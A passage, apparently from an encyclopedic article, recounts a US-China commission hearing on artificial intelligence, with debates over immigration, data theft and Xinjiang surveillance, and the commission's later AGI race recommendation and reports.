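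Talent worried that Beijing would let Americans pay for the discoveries and then steal them. Toner shared some of that concern, but said AI differed from a formula for rocket fuel, which a researcher could carry home and use at once. The two most popular software platforms for building AI came from Google and Facebook, and developers in China used them too. She thought this worldwide use gave the American companies an advantage that could not be stolen.

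Toner's answer depended on what was worth stealing. Michael Wessel, another commissioner, was thinking of data, such as the medical records that hackers had taken from the health insurer Anthem. Toner had argued that data was useful only for particular problems, as shopping records are for predicting shopping, and that calling it "the new oil" was an exaggeration. But she agreed with Wessel that the United States needed to spend much more on cybersecurity.

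Toner's main proposal was easier immigration. Fifty-nine percent of the computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States had been born abroad, and more than 85 percent of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computing and engineering said they intended to stay. She said keeping such people out would be "a dream come true for the Chinese government". Lewis asked whether they might take home what they learned and use it against the United States. She agreed that this was a risk for weapons and a few other sensitive applications, but said that a student could read most of the rest on the internet in China. She favored rejecting applicants with strong ties to institutions of concern, who she said were a very small minority, without delaying everyone else.

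Kania also wanted the country to stay open to foreign scientists, but put more weight on the danger. Some Chinese military scientists had hidden their affiliations while doing research abroad, and Chinese organizations were recruiting in places such as Silicon Valley and Boston. She proposed scrutinizing those organizations more closely.

### The dispute over Xinjiang

Toner and Kania disagreed openly about how much AI mattered to the repression in Xinjiang. Toner called the treatment of the Uyghurs horrific and said it deserved the US government's attention, but she did not think a discussion of AI was the right place for it. She wrote that the facial recognition and predictive policing used there were straightforward applications of widely available tools. The authorities also relied on checkpoints, phone searches and informers. In her view, the Communist Party's willingness to oppress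 people mattered most, and withholding technology would not change that. She feared that focusing on AI would lead Congress to adopt controls that hurt American research and did nothing for the Uyghurs.

Toner told Lewis that the role of AI had been "a little overstated". Kania said she disagreed, but Cleveland moved the panel on for lack of time. Jeffrey Fiedler returned to the subject, asking Toner whether she would bar American companies from investing in Chinese firms that helped to surveil and oppress people in Xinjiang. She said the idea deserved consideration but she did not know enough to give a yes or no. Fiedler replied that he had been having this argument for twenty years. He said everybody could see that a cattle prod should be sanctioned, but once the harm became less direct, people found "all kinds of intellectual arguments". Toner then said an investment ban should probably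 be at the top of the list of responses.

Kania said that surveillance technology was "really at the heart" of the repression. She said people feared even incomplete systems, and cited a Human Rights Watch activist who had told her that people in Xinjiang were afraid to speak.

Toner and Kania were partly answering different questions. Toner asked whether the United States could stop the repression by restricting technology, while Kania described what surveillance did to the people under it. Cameras can be central to a police state even when they are too common for anyone to withhold. Fiedler's proposal to ban investment in particular companies avoided much of this difficulty because it would not restrict research or require proof that the companies' technology was advanced.

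### Bartholomew's part

Eight of the twelve commissioners questioned the AI panel. Bartholomew did not, and Cleveland ran out of time and said she would submit her questions in writing. Bartholomew and Cleveland signed the 26 June letter reporting the hearing to Congress. It was addressed to two people, including Bartholomew's former employer, Nancy Pelosi, who was by then Speaker of the House.

In her statement on the release of the annual report that November, Bartholomew spoke about military-civil fusion and surveillance but never used the term "artificial intelligence". She said that the overlap between "civilian" Chinese companies and the military made it more likely that American researchers and companies were helping to improve the PLA. Several of the report's recommendations dealt with that risk, including closer monitoring of American commercial and university partnerships with China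 on dual-use technologies, and the return of a higher education board to improve standards for protecting national security in academic research.

The second idea is probably linked to the June hearing. Kania's written testimony cited a 2018 letter in which the American Council on Education, which represents universities, urged the FBI to reestablish its National Security Higher Education Advisory Board. A board on which universities could be heard was also a fairly mild measure, as was monitoring partnerships rather than banning them. Toner had asked the Commission to give researchers information about Chinese institutions wherever it could, and to keep restrictions narrow. But she had also warned against treating AI as an ordinary dual-use technology, a distinction Bartholomew did not make when she spoke of dual-use technologies.

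On Xinjiang, Bartholomew's position was closer to Kania's. She said Beijing was using "surveillance equipment and other advanced technology, including QR codes, DNA, and facial recognition" in its campaign against the Uyghurs. She also said Americans had to recognize a "direct linkage" between China's conduct at home and its desire for global leadership. She did not say how much the technology mattered compared with checkpoints and informers, and her statement proposed no ban on it.

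She had made similar arguments about internet censorship in 2006 and 2007, and facial recognition gave the same government a newer tool. On record, she was interested in how Beijing used technology and whether Americans were helping, and she said little about AI itself.

### The AGI recommendation of 2024

Bartholomew had left the Commission by the time it made its best-known recommendation on AI. In its report of 19 November 2024, the Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence.

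In the full definition on its *Recommendations* page, the Commission says AGI "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", a higher standard than matching human abilities. To reach AGI, the Commission proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies the highest priority rating, which would put those orders ahead of others.

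Commissioner Jacob Helberg had co-chaired that February's hearing on emerging technologies, recorded in the Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). He defended the proposal to Reuters, saying that China was racing toward AGI and that countries quick to exploit new technology had often shifted the balance of power.

Critics thought the evidence that China was racing to build AGI was thin. Later testimony and the Commission's own research support them. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology. *Two Loops* (2026), the Commission's paper on China's open AI models, says that the Chinese term "general AI" refers to broadly capable systems for goals such as higher manufacturing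 productivity. Neither source rules out a Chinese company building AGI.

There is no known comment from Bartholomew on the proposal.

The Commission's later special studies were on other subjects, including manufacturing, energy and space in 2025, according to *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news story from Radio Free Asia, whose board Bartholomew had joined. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights", meaning from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's summary, which does not list all 30 recommendations, mentions no AGI program. It describes a proposal to require independent security reviews and time-limited permits before Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are used in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings in the United States. Exporters of advanced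 AI chips to China would also have to certify that their sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans needed.
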